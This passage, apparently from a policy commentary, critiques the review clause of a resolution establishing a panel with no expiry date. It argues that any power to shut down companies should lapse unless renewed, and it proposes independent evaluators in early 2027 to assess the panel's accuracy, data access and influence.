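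However, the resolution sets no criteria for the decision, names no outside evaluator, and doesn't specify what happens if governments fail to decide. In that case, the Panel would probably continue because it has no expiry date. That is a reasonable default for a body that only supplies information, but a power to shut down companies should lapse unless members renew it.

Governments could make the review more useful by appointing independent evaluators early in 2027 to assess the Panel's accuracy, its access to company data and its influence on policy. The review would be a formality if the Assembly then renewed the mandate in a single sentence without responding to the evaluation.
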